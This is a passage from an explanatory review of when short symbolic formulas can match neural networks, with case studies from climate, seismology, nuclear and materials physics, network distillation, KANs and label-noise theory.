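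*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examines an earlier version of the same work, which forecast weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. In that version, a neural network seemed to beat a linear model. Alim found that once the linear model also had its own baseline level for each map square, as the network already did, the network's lead shrank to 3.4 percent and was not statistically significant. That gain came from a single week in a single square, out of 4,420 such cases. Without that case, the network was 0.7 percent worse.

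Alim also found that ETAS predicts too few weekly counts of three or more earthquakes. It expected 0.72 such counts in the test period, but there were six. The best improvement was to add one constant to the formula, which lets counts vary more than pure chance would allow. This raised the expected number to 4.45, and the remaining difference from six is consistent with chance.

### Cloud cover in climate models

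Clouds are a harder case for short formulas because the data are plentiful and the neural network predicts well. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, and clouds are much smaller than that. The model therefore needs a rule that estimates the cloudy share of each box from the box's average conditions.

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, took data from a global simulation with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres, fine enough to show individual storms, and averaged it over boxes about 80 kilometres wide. They compared many kinds of model on the same validation data. To search for equations, they used PySR and another symbolic regression program, starting from the five inputs that were most useful to a network: relative humidity, its change with height, temperature, cloud water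 and cloud ice.

The equation they chose is a sum of three parts, with 11 constants by their count. The humidity and temperature part is, in rounded numbers,

0.44 + 1.16·h − 0.0145·t + 2.03·h² + 0.00066·t²·h

where h is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.60, and t is the temperature minus its average of −16 °C. At average humidity and temperature this part gives a cloud cover of 44 percent. Raising the humidity by 10 percentage points adds about 14 points, and each extra degree of warmth removes about 1.5.

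Another part subtracts 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06), where w and i are cloud water and ice in milligrams per kilogram of air. With neither present, it subtracts 94 points and the sky is nearly clear. With 5 milligrams of water it subtracts 19 points, and with 5 milligrams of ice only 6. The remaining part depends on how humidity changes with height, and picks out the thin, low clouds over the ocean that coarse climate models tend to miss.

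The equation does not match the best neural network, although Grundner and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of neural networks. Its R² is 0.94, and the best network's works out at about 0.98. The equation's mean squared error is 104 squared percentage points and the network's is 30.5, so the equation is typically off by 10 points of cloud cover and the network by 5.5. With hundreds of millions of samples, a gap of that size can't be an accident of sampling.

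The best network had the advantage of 24 inputs to the equation's five. It has three hidden layers of 64 units, with about 10,000 weights and constants in total. But a network with the same five inputs as the equation also beat it, with an R² of 0.96, and so did a network with only four. The researchers found that networks with four to seven inputs could shrink to about a tenth of their size with little loss. So the choice is between an equation with 11 constants and a network with somewhat under a thousand weights and constants.

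Part of the gap may come from the search, since PySR worked from 5,000 random samples in runs of about eight hours and may have missed better equations of the same length. The researchers also noticed that the networks predict more accurately with fewer inputs, which suggests that the relationship contains structure the equations lack. Using PySR to find a separate equation for each of four cloud types raised the total number of constants to 33 and the overall error from 104 to 113.

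### Clouds closer to observation

The equation did have one clear advantage when Grundner and colleagues moved their models to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Cloud water and ice have different distributions in ERA5 than in the simulation, and every model predicted badly without adjustment. They then retuned each model's constants on a small sample of ERA5 and tested it on the whole record.

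| Test | Equation | Network with the same five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 104 | about 66 |
| ERA5, retuned on one column of air at one moment | 148 | 200 |
| ERA5, retuned on 100 columns at 1,368 moments | 62 | 29 |

The figures are mean squared errors in squared percentage points, and some are calculated from others that Grundner and colleagues give. With data from a single column of air, the equation was the best model. It had only 11 constants to adjust, which limited how far wrong it could go. With more data the networks overtook it, and it ended with twice the network's error. The final ranking of the models was the same on ERA5 as on the simulation.

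The equation was also easier to check against physics and correct. More humid air should never mean less cloud. Grundner and colleagues used algebra to find where their equation breaks this rule, then fixed it by replacing very low humidities with a minimum value. The change affects about 1 percent of cases and doesn't worsen the fit. Their network broke the same rule at humidities above 95 percent, and they saw no similarly easy fix.

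An equation that predicts cloud cover well in isolation may not improve a climate model, because the model's other parts already compensate for errors in its old cloud rule. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) reports that an equation for cloud cover, combined with automatic retuning, reduced errors in the full climate model ICON. Because the two were combined, the improvement can't be credited to the equation alone.

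### Colliding nuclei

Networks outperformed formulas in a recent nuclear physics study. To learn about dense nuclear matter, physicists smash gold nuclei together, measure how the protons stream out, and compare the results with a simulation. The simulation has two unknown settings, X for how often particles inside the nuclei collide and K for how hard nuclear matter is to compress. Because the simulation is slow, Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, trained small networks and PySR to imitate it, using 90 to 120 simulated cases at each of eight beam energies.

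Predicting the proton flow from X and K is easy for both. At seven of the eight energies, both had an average R² above 0.98. One of the flow formulas, for a beam energy of 400 MeV per nucleon, is

F₁ = X·(−0.204·X + 0.000386·K + 0.742) − 0.169

One formula has 13 symbols and an R² of 0.99. The PySR formulas were also faster to use, taking 6 to 13 seconds for a million evaluations, while the networks took about five to seven minutes. But the formulas took longer to fit, between one minute and half an hour, compared with fractions of a second for most of the networks.

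PySR was less consistent than the networks on the eighth dataset. Its formulas' R² ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 over five runs, while the networks had an R² of 0.97 with little variation between runs. A user who runs PySR once can't tell whether its formula is near the top or bottom of that range without testing it on held-out data.

The networks and formulas also performed differently on the reverse problem, which physicists care about most because it infers X and K from measured flows. Both methods recovered X well at the first seven energies, but K was much harder. The average R² for K was only 0.35 at the lowest beam energy and peaked at 0.89, at 800 MeV per nucleon. The networks were consistently more accurate than the formulas at predicting K. On the eighth dataset, the networks improved on a linear regression by more than 0.2 in R² in four runs out of five, while the formulas improved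 on it in only one.

Cox and colleagues suggest two reasons. They allowed only arithmetic and powers in the formulas, and some of the networks' predictions, plotted as surfaces, have ripples that a sine could represent more easily. Alternatively, the two flow measurements may not contain enough information about K. They point out that predictions are too high when K is low and too low when K is high.

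Even the best possible predictor would show that pattern. When the inputs say little about K, its predictions stay near the average, so they are too high for low values and too low for high ones. With an R² of 0.35, its error shifts by 0.65 on average for every unit that K rises. The pattern is therefore no evidence of a missing function, but the networks' steady lead is, because they had the same two inputs.

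### Defects in thin materials

Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, show how much the form of the inputs matters. They studied sheets only a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide, in which some atoms are missing or replaced. They wanted to predict how much energy it takes to form these defects, and the size of a gap in the material's energy levels that governs how it conducts electricity.

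A sheet in their data has 192 atoms, or 576 coordinates, far too many for symbolic regression. They assumed instead that the energy is a sum over pairs of defects and that each pair contributes an amount that depends only on the distance between the two. They then searched for one short formula for each type of pair, with up to 20 simulated sheets for each. For two missing atoms, one molybdenum and one sulfur, at distance x, the search found

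E = 4.895 + (cos(0.5)·cos(8 − 2x) − 1)·x²·e^(−x)

The cosine makes the energy rise and fall with distance, and e^(−x) makes the effect fade. Electrons in a metal form similar waves around an impurity, so the formula suggests a mechanism as well as fitting the data.

The researchers compared their formulas with four models that take in the whole sheet. Three are graph networks, which treat atoms as points joined by links, and one uses boosted trees. For formation energy, the formulas had a smaller average error than the best graph network, MEGNet, in all seven tests. For the energy gap, their error was smaller in only one of seven.

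A second version of MEGNet takes only the defects as input and ignores the ordinary atoms between them, the same simplification the formulas rely on. Against this version, the formulas lost 12 of 14 tests, tied one and won one. On sheets with many defects, the formulas' error in formation energy was two to three times the network's. Most of the formulas' success against the other models therefore came from leaving out the ordinary atoms.

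The formulas were based on less data, from sheets with two defects, while the networks also trained on sheets with more. The tests included sheets with up to 25. Adding up pairs also leaves out interactions among three or more defects, which matter more as the defects crowd together. Adding terms for groups of three could capture some of these interactions, but it would require many more simulations.

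### Selected successes and weak rivals

Five fields are a small and uneven sample. Researchers who try symbolic regression and get a poor formula have little reason to publish it. If twenty groups tried and only the four that found a good formula published, a reader would see four successes in four attempts. Nobody counts the failures, so published cases can show that a formula can match a network, but not how often this happens.

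Selection also happens within the studies. Grundner and colleagues picked their equation from about 600 candidates, partly by its score on the same validation data they used to report its accuracy. Cox and colleagues ran PySR 25 times for each problem and chose among the results. When several formulas were equally good, they preferred the one most like the network's prediction, so the network slightly influenced which formula it was compared with. At the lowest energy, their chosen formula for K has an R² of 0.48, compared with an average of 0.35 across runs.

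A weak baseline can bias the comparison towards either formulas or networks. Researchers who favour formulas may compare them with a network that nobody tuned for the task, as the mobility study partly did. Researchers who favour networks have compared them with untuned simple models, and more often. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers from 1994 to 2019 that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Virtually all reported good results, but only 47 percent compared the network with anything else. Most of those comparisons were with other machine learning methods, which may not have been tuned as carefully as the network.

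Chance can also determine the result of a comparison, because networks start from random values. Alim found that an earlier table of results used only one random start. With more starts, five of the six effects changed sign.

Alim's second version shows a better way to run such a study. After finishing the analysis, Alim wrote down predictions, downloaded the earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026 and tested every model on them without changing anything. Three of the predictions were wrong, and Alim reported them along with the rest. One of the failures was a simple model that had seemed sound on the old data but forecast far too high on the new data.

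## Can a trained network be turned into a formula without losing accuracy?

In every comparison so far, the formula and the network were fitted separately to the same data. Researchers can also train the network first and then search for a formula that reproduces what it computes, which they call distillation. A formula fitted to data may match a network's accuracy while following a different rule. But if a formula reproduces what the network computes, then the function the network learned can be written far more briefly than its thousands of weights.

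A failed distillation is harder to interpret. The program may have missed a short formula that exists, or the network may compute a simple function in a roundabout way that makes the formula hard to find.

Distillation can make it easier to find a formula, because a trained network returns an output for any input and may have smoothed out some of the noise, as it seemed to do in Ioannou and colleagues' bacterial example. The formula can be useful without matching the network everywhere, and it can predict real outcomes better if it differs from the network where the network is wrong.

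### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Symbolic regression cannot copy a network with dozens of inputs all at once. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore built a network out of smaller parts and fitted a formula to each part.

They used a graph network, whose linked points can represent particles that attract one another. For each pair, a small "message" network takes the properties of both particles, such as mass and position, and returns a list of numbers. The program adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and another small network turns that sum into the particle's acceleration. The two networks train together on simulated motion.

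After training, the researchers recorded the message network's inputs and outputs for 5,000 pairs and ran Eureqa, a symbolic regression program, on them. To get a complete formula, they did the same with the other small network, replaced both networks with their formulas, and refit the constants on the original data.

Splitting the problem makes the search far smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately covers two billion formulas. When the researchers ran Eureqa on the raw data for all the particles in a six-particle system, without a network, it returned a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

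### Why the channel has to be narrow

The method depends on how many numbers each message contains. The network adds up messages just as forces add up. If it predicts correctly for any number of particles, then applying the second network to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. The second network must therefore be linear. If each message has exactly as many numbers as the force has components, that linear function can be inverted, so the message must be the force itself, apart from a fixed rotation or stretching.

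This argument fails when each message has 100 numbers, because the network can spread the force across many of them and mix in terms that the second network ignores. Cranmer and colleagues compared four kinds of channel on eight simulated systems, which covered charges, springs and two gravity-like forces, each in two and three dimensions.

| Message channel | Force laws recovered | How well the true force explains the main message numbers (R²) | Network's test error, springs in 2D |
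|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0 of 8 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.047 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, as many as the force has | 8 of 8 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.046 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 of 8 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.045 |
| 100 numbers, with added noise and a penalty on information | 4 of 8 | 0.19–0.88 | 1.7 |

The network with the wide channel predicted the springs as well as the one with the narrow channel, but the search recovered no formula from the wide one. So failing to distil a formula from a network is not evidence that the network has learned something complicated. The narrow channel worked every time, but the researchers had to know the right width in advance. With the penalty on size they don't need to know it, because the penalty pushes unneeded numbers towards zero.

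For a force that weakens as 1/r in two dimensions, one number of the narrow message became

(4.59·m₂·Δy − 15.5·m₂·Δx) / r²

where m₂ is the other particle's mass, Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis, and r is the total distance. This is the correct law, with the two directions mixed by a rotation. Its average error against the network is 0.47. The next shorter formula leaves m₂ out of one term and has an error of 2.48, while the longest one on the list only gets down to 0.38. The message network has more than 90,000 weights, and the formula that replaces it has two constants.

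### Dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulated universe, dark matter collects into clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much more matter than average surrounds each halo, using the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. The simulation had 215,854 halos, with an average of 71 neighbours each.

The network started with 100 message numbers and a penalty on their size, and training left only one of them active. The formula that the researchers extracted is

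excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃·M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆·rⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is the halo's own mass, and the sum runs over its neighbours, with masses Mⱼ and distances rⱼ. The formula has seven constants. After refitting, its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand and 0.421 for a constant prediction.

The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight drops sharply around a certain radius. A neighbour 20 percent inside that radius counts nearly in full, and one 20 percent outside it counts for about a fortieth. The formula is therefore close to adding up the mass within a fixed radius, which is what the hand-designed formula does. The researchers chose the hand-designed formula's radius instead of fitting it, so part of the improvement may come from a better radius.

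To test extrapolation, they removed the 20 percent of halos with the greatest excess, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula from it. This formula had the same form as the first.

| Average error | Halos used for training | Densest 20 percent, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

Inside the training range, replacing the network with the formula raised the error by 28 percent. Outside that range, the formula's error was 37 percent lower than the network's. The 28 percent figure may be an overestimate, because it was measured on halos that the network had trained on, where a flexible model has an advantage. Both results come from one simulation and one way of dividing its data.

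### The law of gravity from real orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to observations of the solar system. The data were NASA's record of the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. It used the first 30 years for training and the last three for validation.

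A network took the displacement between two bodies and returned a force. The program added the forces on each body and divided the sum by a number representing the body's mass. Training found the masses along with the force, except the Sun's mass, which was set to 1 to fix the scale.

PySR then searched for a formula for the force, using 500 recorded examples and the four arithmetic operations. Newton's law, a force proportional to both masses and to 1/r², scored best among more than a hundred million candidates. The researchers replaced the network with this formula and fitted the masses again, and the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were mostly for bodies that barely affect the others, such as small moons, because the orbits contain little information about the masses of these bodies.

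The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's error in predicting acceleration over the next half hour was only about 0.2 percent, but a three-year forecast takes more than 52,000 such steps, and its predicted orbits began to drift after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses. When the true law is short, a short formula can match it but is too simple to reproduce the network's errors.

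Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network, randomly rotated the data so that no direction was special, and used logarithms of distance and force. This left only one function of two masses and a distance to discover. They also knew the law they were looking for, which makes it easier to choose a good set-up than it would be for an unknown law.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

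Another way to make a network easier to convert is to build it from curves that a person can look at. The idea comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. For any continuous function f of n inputs on a bounded region, there are one-variable functions Φ and φ such that

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q,₁(x₁) + … + φ_q,ₙ(xₙ) ), for q = 1 to 2n + 1

With two inputs, this takes five outer functions and ten inner ones. Addition is the only operation that combines different inputs. Multiplication, for example, can be written as

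x·y = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

which uses only sums and squares.

Like Yarotsky's fixed-size networks, the theorem moves the complexity into the pieces, here one-variable functions that can be extremely jagged, even fractal. Training may never find such functions, so most researchers regarded the theorem as useless for machine learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, argued that functions in science are usually smooth and built up in steps, so a network with more layers than the theorem requires could represent them with smooth curves, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

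In the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) of Liu and colleagues, every connection between two units has its own adjustable curve, and each unit adds up its inputs. The curves are splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Liu and colleagues proved that if a function has a smooth representation of this kind, the error can shrink as 1/G⁴, where G is the number of pieces in each cubic spline, so doubling the pieces can cut the error sixteenfold. In their tests on exp(sin(πx) + y²), the error fell more slowly, roughly as 1/G³. With 1,000 training points and 15 curves, the test error began to rise beyond about 50 pieces per curve, as the network started to overfit.

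### Claims and fairer comparisons

Liu and colleagues reported that KANs beat ordinary networks of the same size on all 15 special functions they tried, and called them promising alternatives. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, then compared the two over a wider range of tasks, holding either the number of parameters or the amount of computation equal. Holding these equal matters because a KAN uses many more parameters per connection. By their count, a connection with a cubic spline of 20 pieces has 26 parameters, while an ordinary connection has one.

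At equal size, ordinary networks did better than KANs on six of eight machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. KANs did better on seven of eight mathematical functions taken from the original KAN study. With equal computation, KANs did better on only two of those functions, worse on one and about as well on the other five. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline-shaped units, those networks matched or beat KANs on all eight functions. The advantage therefore came from the splines rather than from placing them on the connections. Yu and colleagues recorded each model's best test score during training, so their results overstate how well both kinds of network perform.

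More recent work has added to the case against KANs as general predictors. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compares KANs with ordinary networks on 12 classification datasets. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took more than 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the ordinary networks rarely took more than five. The remaining appeal of KANs is that it may be possible to turn them into formulas.

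### Replacing curves with named functions

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the conversion on exp(sin(πx) + y²). They trained a KAN with two inputs, five hidden units and one output, using a penalty that favours few active connections. Four of the hidden units were useless, and pruning them left three curves that looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The program then fitted c·g(a·x + b) + d to each curve, where g is the sine, square or exponential function. Further training of a, b, c and d reduced the error to the limit of the computer's precision, and the formula was exact.

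This example had no noise, and the true formula needs only three curves. A KAN can also fit well without learning the functions that make up the true formula. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a KAN that fitted sin(x + y²) fairly well, although none of its curves resembled the sine or the square. Letting the network switch off connections made the first layer readable, but the sine was still spread over two layers. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) also notes that accurate predictions don't ensure curves with simple formulas, so it includes named functions during training.

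Replacing a network's curves with formulas one at a time can make the final formula very inaccurate, even when the curves are readable. Between −0.5 and 0.5, cos x and exp(−x²/2) differ by less than 0.005, but at x = 3 they equal −0.99 and 0.01. A program that fits only a short stretch of a curve can therefore easily choose the wrong formula. An error in an early curve also passes through all the later ones. In exp(sin(πx) + y²), overestimating the sum by 0.1 raises the output by about 10 percent, and overestimating it by 0.5 raises the output by about 65 percent.

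Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, measured how much accuracy is lost in the conversion on ten physics formulas. The standard method takes each curve in the network separately, fits 25 named functions to it, and keeps the closest. Their alternative puts each candidate into the network, briefly retrains the whole network, and keeps the candidate that gives it the smallest error. They repeated the conversion with different network widths, penalties and amounts of pruning, and compared median errors.

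| Physics formula | Standard replacement | Best method tested | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 (friction) | 9.49 | 0.0212 | 99.8% |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | 99.1% |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00209 | 88.9% |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | 13.6% |

The errors are mean squared errors on test data, and the labels refer to equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The friction law, F = μN, has only three symbols and is a product of two inputs. If both inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 5, their product has a variance of about 26, so the standard method left more than a third of the variation unexplained.

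Testing candidates inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the standard replacement gave the lowest error when it started from a KAN with a different kind of curve. Putting named functions into the network from the start was less reliable, and with one fixed group of settings it produced no usable result for two formulas. All these figures combine the error of the original KAN with the loss from converting it, so they are clearer evidence that the conversion method matters than of how much accuracy is lost in conversion.

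*Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares formulas for the masses of eight related particles, including the proton and the neutron. The rule for these masses is already known. The KAN's formula had the known form and a typical error of 1.10 MeV, on masses of around 1,000 MeV. PySR had an error of 3.18 MeV with the same two inputs. With extra inputs, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, but its formula had the wrong form. Eight masses are too few to identify the right rule by accuracy alone.

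### Reading a formula out of a classifier

A network that sorts cases into two classes is hard to turn into a formula for a different reason. Suppose a point belongs to class A when x² + 2y² > 1. The rules (x² + 2y²)³ > 1 and exp(x² + 2y²) > e label every point the same way as this rule does, so training on labels does little to favor any of the three. The network ends up computing φ(x² + 2y²), where φ is some increasing function that depends on chance details of training and usually has no short formula. A formula that copied the network's output would also have to copy φ.

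Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, removes φ by using gradients. The gradient of a function at a point lists its slope along each input, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. If f = φ(g), the chain rule gives

∇f = φ′(g)·∇g

Since φ′(g) is a positive number, it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. At the point (1, 1), the gradient of x² + 2y² is (2, 4), and the gradient of its cube is (54, 108). Both become (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length one.

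Wetzel also proves the converse, that in regions without holes, functions whose gradients always point the same way are transformations of each other. This is true only if all points with the same value of g are connected. If g has two separate hills, the network could stretch each one differently without changing the direction of any gradient.

The method trains a classifier, removes its final S-shaped function, and computes the scaled gradients at the data points. PySR then searches for a formula whose scaled gradients match those of the classifier. The search does not determine the formula's threshold, but finding it requires fitting only one number.

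Wetzel tested the method on six rules with two to six inputs, using networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. By Wetzel's count, it recovered the exact form of four rules and a close approximation of the other two. Fitting a formula directly to the labels recovered three. The experiments show what the network had learned, but Wetzel did not measure how many cases the formulas classified correctly, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost in the conversion.

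One of the two approximations may be better than it looks. The true rule was

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1

and the method returned x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²). Wetzel treats this as a failure to learn the division. But a ratio with a positive denominator exceeds 1 exactly when the top exceeds the bottom, so with a threshold of zero the two rules label every case identically. The labels fix only the boundary between the classes, and the network is free to choose how its output varies on either side.

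Another experiment shows why distilling a network differs from fitting a formula to the data. In one class both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were above 1, and in the other both were below 1. PySR's formula, fitted to the labels, used only x₁x₂. Wetzel's method showed that the network had used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Either rule separates the classes, so PySR's formula classified the data well but described the network incorrectly.

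### Networks that don't come apart

Distillation worked in the gravity and dark-matter examples because each part of the network had only a few relevant inputs. Gravity acts between pairs of bodies, so one formula works for every pair in the solar system. Formulas for pairs are not enough when three or more objects affect one another jointly, as in Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin's crowded defects.

Long formulas are also hard to find, even when a network helps with the search. *KAN-SR* (2025) uses a KAN to guide symbolic regression on a standard set of physics formulas. It recovered 93 percent of the easy formulas, 60 percent of the medium ones and 12 percent of the hard ones, while PySR recovered 60, 30 and 4 percent. With irrelevant columns added to the data, KAN-SR still recovered 87, 55 and 10 percent, but PySR fell to 20, 5 and 0 percent. The PySR figures come from an earlier evaluation by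 other researchers, so differences in computing time may explain part of the gap. The network helped the search ignore irrelevant inputs, but it helped much less with formulas that are hard to find even with the right inputs.

A wide network without a suitable penalty combines these difficulties. To convert the version of Cranmer's graph network with 100 message numbers, a program would have to find a formula for each of the 100, and another that takes all 100 sums as inputs. Even if every formula were short, together they would contain thousands of symbols, and small errors in the first 100 would add up in the last one.

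## Do noise and scarce data explain why a simple formula is enough?

A short formula can score as well as a deep network even when the network could predict better with more or cleaner data. Random errors in the recorded outcomes shrink the measured difference between two models, and a dataset may be too small for the network to learn the detail that the formula leaves out. Noisy outcomes and small datasets are common in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where many reports of simple models matching complex ones come from.

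### How label noise shrinks a gap

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share e of them wrong. Now a random share r of the recorded answers flips. The model appears wrong if it was right and the record flipped, which has probability (1 − e)·r, or if it was wrong and the record did not flip, which has probability e·(1 − r). Adding the two gives

measured error = r + (1 − 2r)·e

Suppose a network has an error rate of 5 percent on correctly labeled cases and a formula has 10 percent. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the measured error rates become 32 and 34 percent, so the gap falls from 5 points to 2. With 1,000 test cases, each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

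Testing both models on the same 1,000 cases is more precise, because only the cases where they disagree affect the gap. If the formula repeats all the network's mistakes and adds 50 of its own, the gap has a standard error of 0.7 points and can still be detected despite the noise. If the two models make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 150 cases, the standard error is 1.2 points, and a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Either way, noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2r and hardly changes its uncertainty. Detecting the gap as reliably as without noise therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many test cases, which is 6.25 times as many when r is 0.3.

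The better model stays better as long as r is below one half. How much the hidden 3 points matter depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the formula is 5 points worse at predicting what happened. If chance decides part of the outcome, such as whether a released prisoner is arrested again within two years, no cleaner record exists and the formula is only 2 points worse.

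The calculation applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that noise is equally likely to flip each one. When the outcome is a number, independent noise adds its variance to every model's mean squared error, so the gap between models stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the total error.

### Many good models, perhaps a simple one among them

Noise can also affect how many different models describe the data about equally well. Breiman called the existence of many such models the "Rashomon effect". In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) used this idea to develop a theory of when simple models are accurate.

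Choose a class of models, a dataset and a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model in the class) + θ

where both errors are on the training data. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set. If a class contains a million decision trees and 200 of them come within a point of the best, the ratio for a tolerance of one point is 0.02 percent.

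The argument is that when many models are good, a simple one is probably among them. Suppose the simple models are a random sample of m models from the complex class, and a share R of that class is good. The chance that every simple model is bad is then about (1 − R)^m. If m is 100,000 and R is 0.0053 percent, that chance is about 0.5 percent. The theorem also guarantees that, with high probability, the best simple model's training error is no higher than the best complex model's true error plus the tolerance and a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 training cases, that margin is about 5 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose.

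Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova and her co-authors call the example artificial. A further theorem replaces the random draw with two other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must change its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. But the theorem doesn't explain why any simple model should do nearly as well as a complex one, because its conditions already guarantee at least one that does.

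The experiments used 38 classification datasets and five algorithms, none of them a neural network. The algorithms were logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which separate classes with a smooth boundary. Nobody can list every model these algorithms might produce, so the researchers estimated the ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven on each split of the data, with a tolerance of 5 points.

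On every dataset tested where the ratio was comparatively large, all five algorithms came within about 5 points of one another and did about as well on test data as on training data. All five also did well on a banknote dataset and on images of handwritten fours and nines, where the ratio was tiny, so good performance does not imply a large ratio.

Semenova and colleagues therefore advise running several standard algorithms and looking for a simpler model if they perform alike. The advice is sensible, but the counting argument does little to support it. The "large" ratios in the experiments were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, more than 10³⁴ times smaller than the 0.0053 percent in the example with 100,000 simple models. The ratio correlated with the success of simple models in the experiments, but the random-sample theorem doesn't explain that correlation at ratios this small. A tolerance of 5 percentage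 points would also count the network and formula with clean errors of 5 and 10 percent as tied.

### From noise to a simpler model, step by step

By the label-noise formula, a model that trails the best by 5 points on clean labels trails by only 2 when 30 percent of the labels flip. For a fixed tolerance, noise can therefore add models to the Rashomon set but cannot remove any, except by chance in a particular sample. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a less direct way that noise leads to simple models, through the choices of the person fitting them.

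The argument begins with the variance of a model's mistakes, where each case counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For a model with a 10 percent error rate, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If 30 percent of the labels flip at random, the error rate rises to 34 percent and the variance to 0.22.

Higher variance makes training results less reliable. The researchers prove a bound on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error, and its main term is

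√( (2σ²/n) · ln(S/δ) )

Here σ² is the largest variance among the good models, n is the number of training cases, S is the number of good models and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.22, this term grows by 58 percent. The bound depends on unobservable quantities, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

Cross-validation shows that the model does worse on new cases than in training, so the analyst limits its complexity, for example by allowing only shallower trees. To simulate this, the researchers added up to 25 percent label noise to four datasets, including records of re-arrest and of loan applicants. As noise increased, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened, and cross-validation selected shallower trees.

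Finally, the Rashomon ratio is larger in the simpler class. Allowing trees one more level of depth adds far more bad trees than good ones. In calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees grew from depth one to seven and as linear models grew from one input to four.

The proof for trees needs strict conditions. Every leaf of every good tree must hold at least θ·n more correctly classified cases than wrongly classified ones, where n is the number of cases and θ is the tolerance. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so at a tolerance of 1 percent it would need at least 1.28·n cases, which is more than the data contain. The theorem can therefore apply only up to depth six at that tolerance, and only up to depth four at 5 percent. The theorem also requires some features to be so poor that no good model can rely on them alone.

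The ratio rises in this last step because the analyst has switched to a smaller class, and that alone does not show that the class contains a model as good as a network. The evidence for that is the cross-validation, where the simpler class did better on fresh cases. A separate experiment is more informative because it kept the class fixed, using trees of depth four. Across 12 datasets, the number of good trees tended to rise as the researchers added noise. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set is mostly experimental.

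They also report that real datasets have between 8 and 38.5 percent label noise. One of the works they cite for that range is about training image classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how noisy a typical table is.

### Noise as a penalty on size

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how much simpler the best model becomes. Suppose an analyst chooses the model with the smallest value of error + λ·size, where λ is the price of each unit of size, such as a leaf in a decision tree. With label noise, the quantity becomes

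r + (1 − 2r)·e + λ·size

The r at the front is the same for every model, so it does not affect the choice. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2r gives

e + (λ/(1 − 2r))·size

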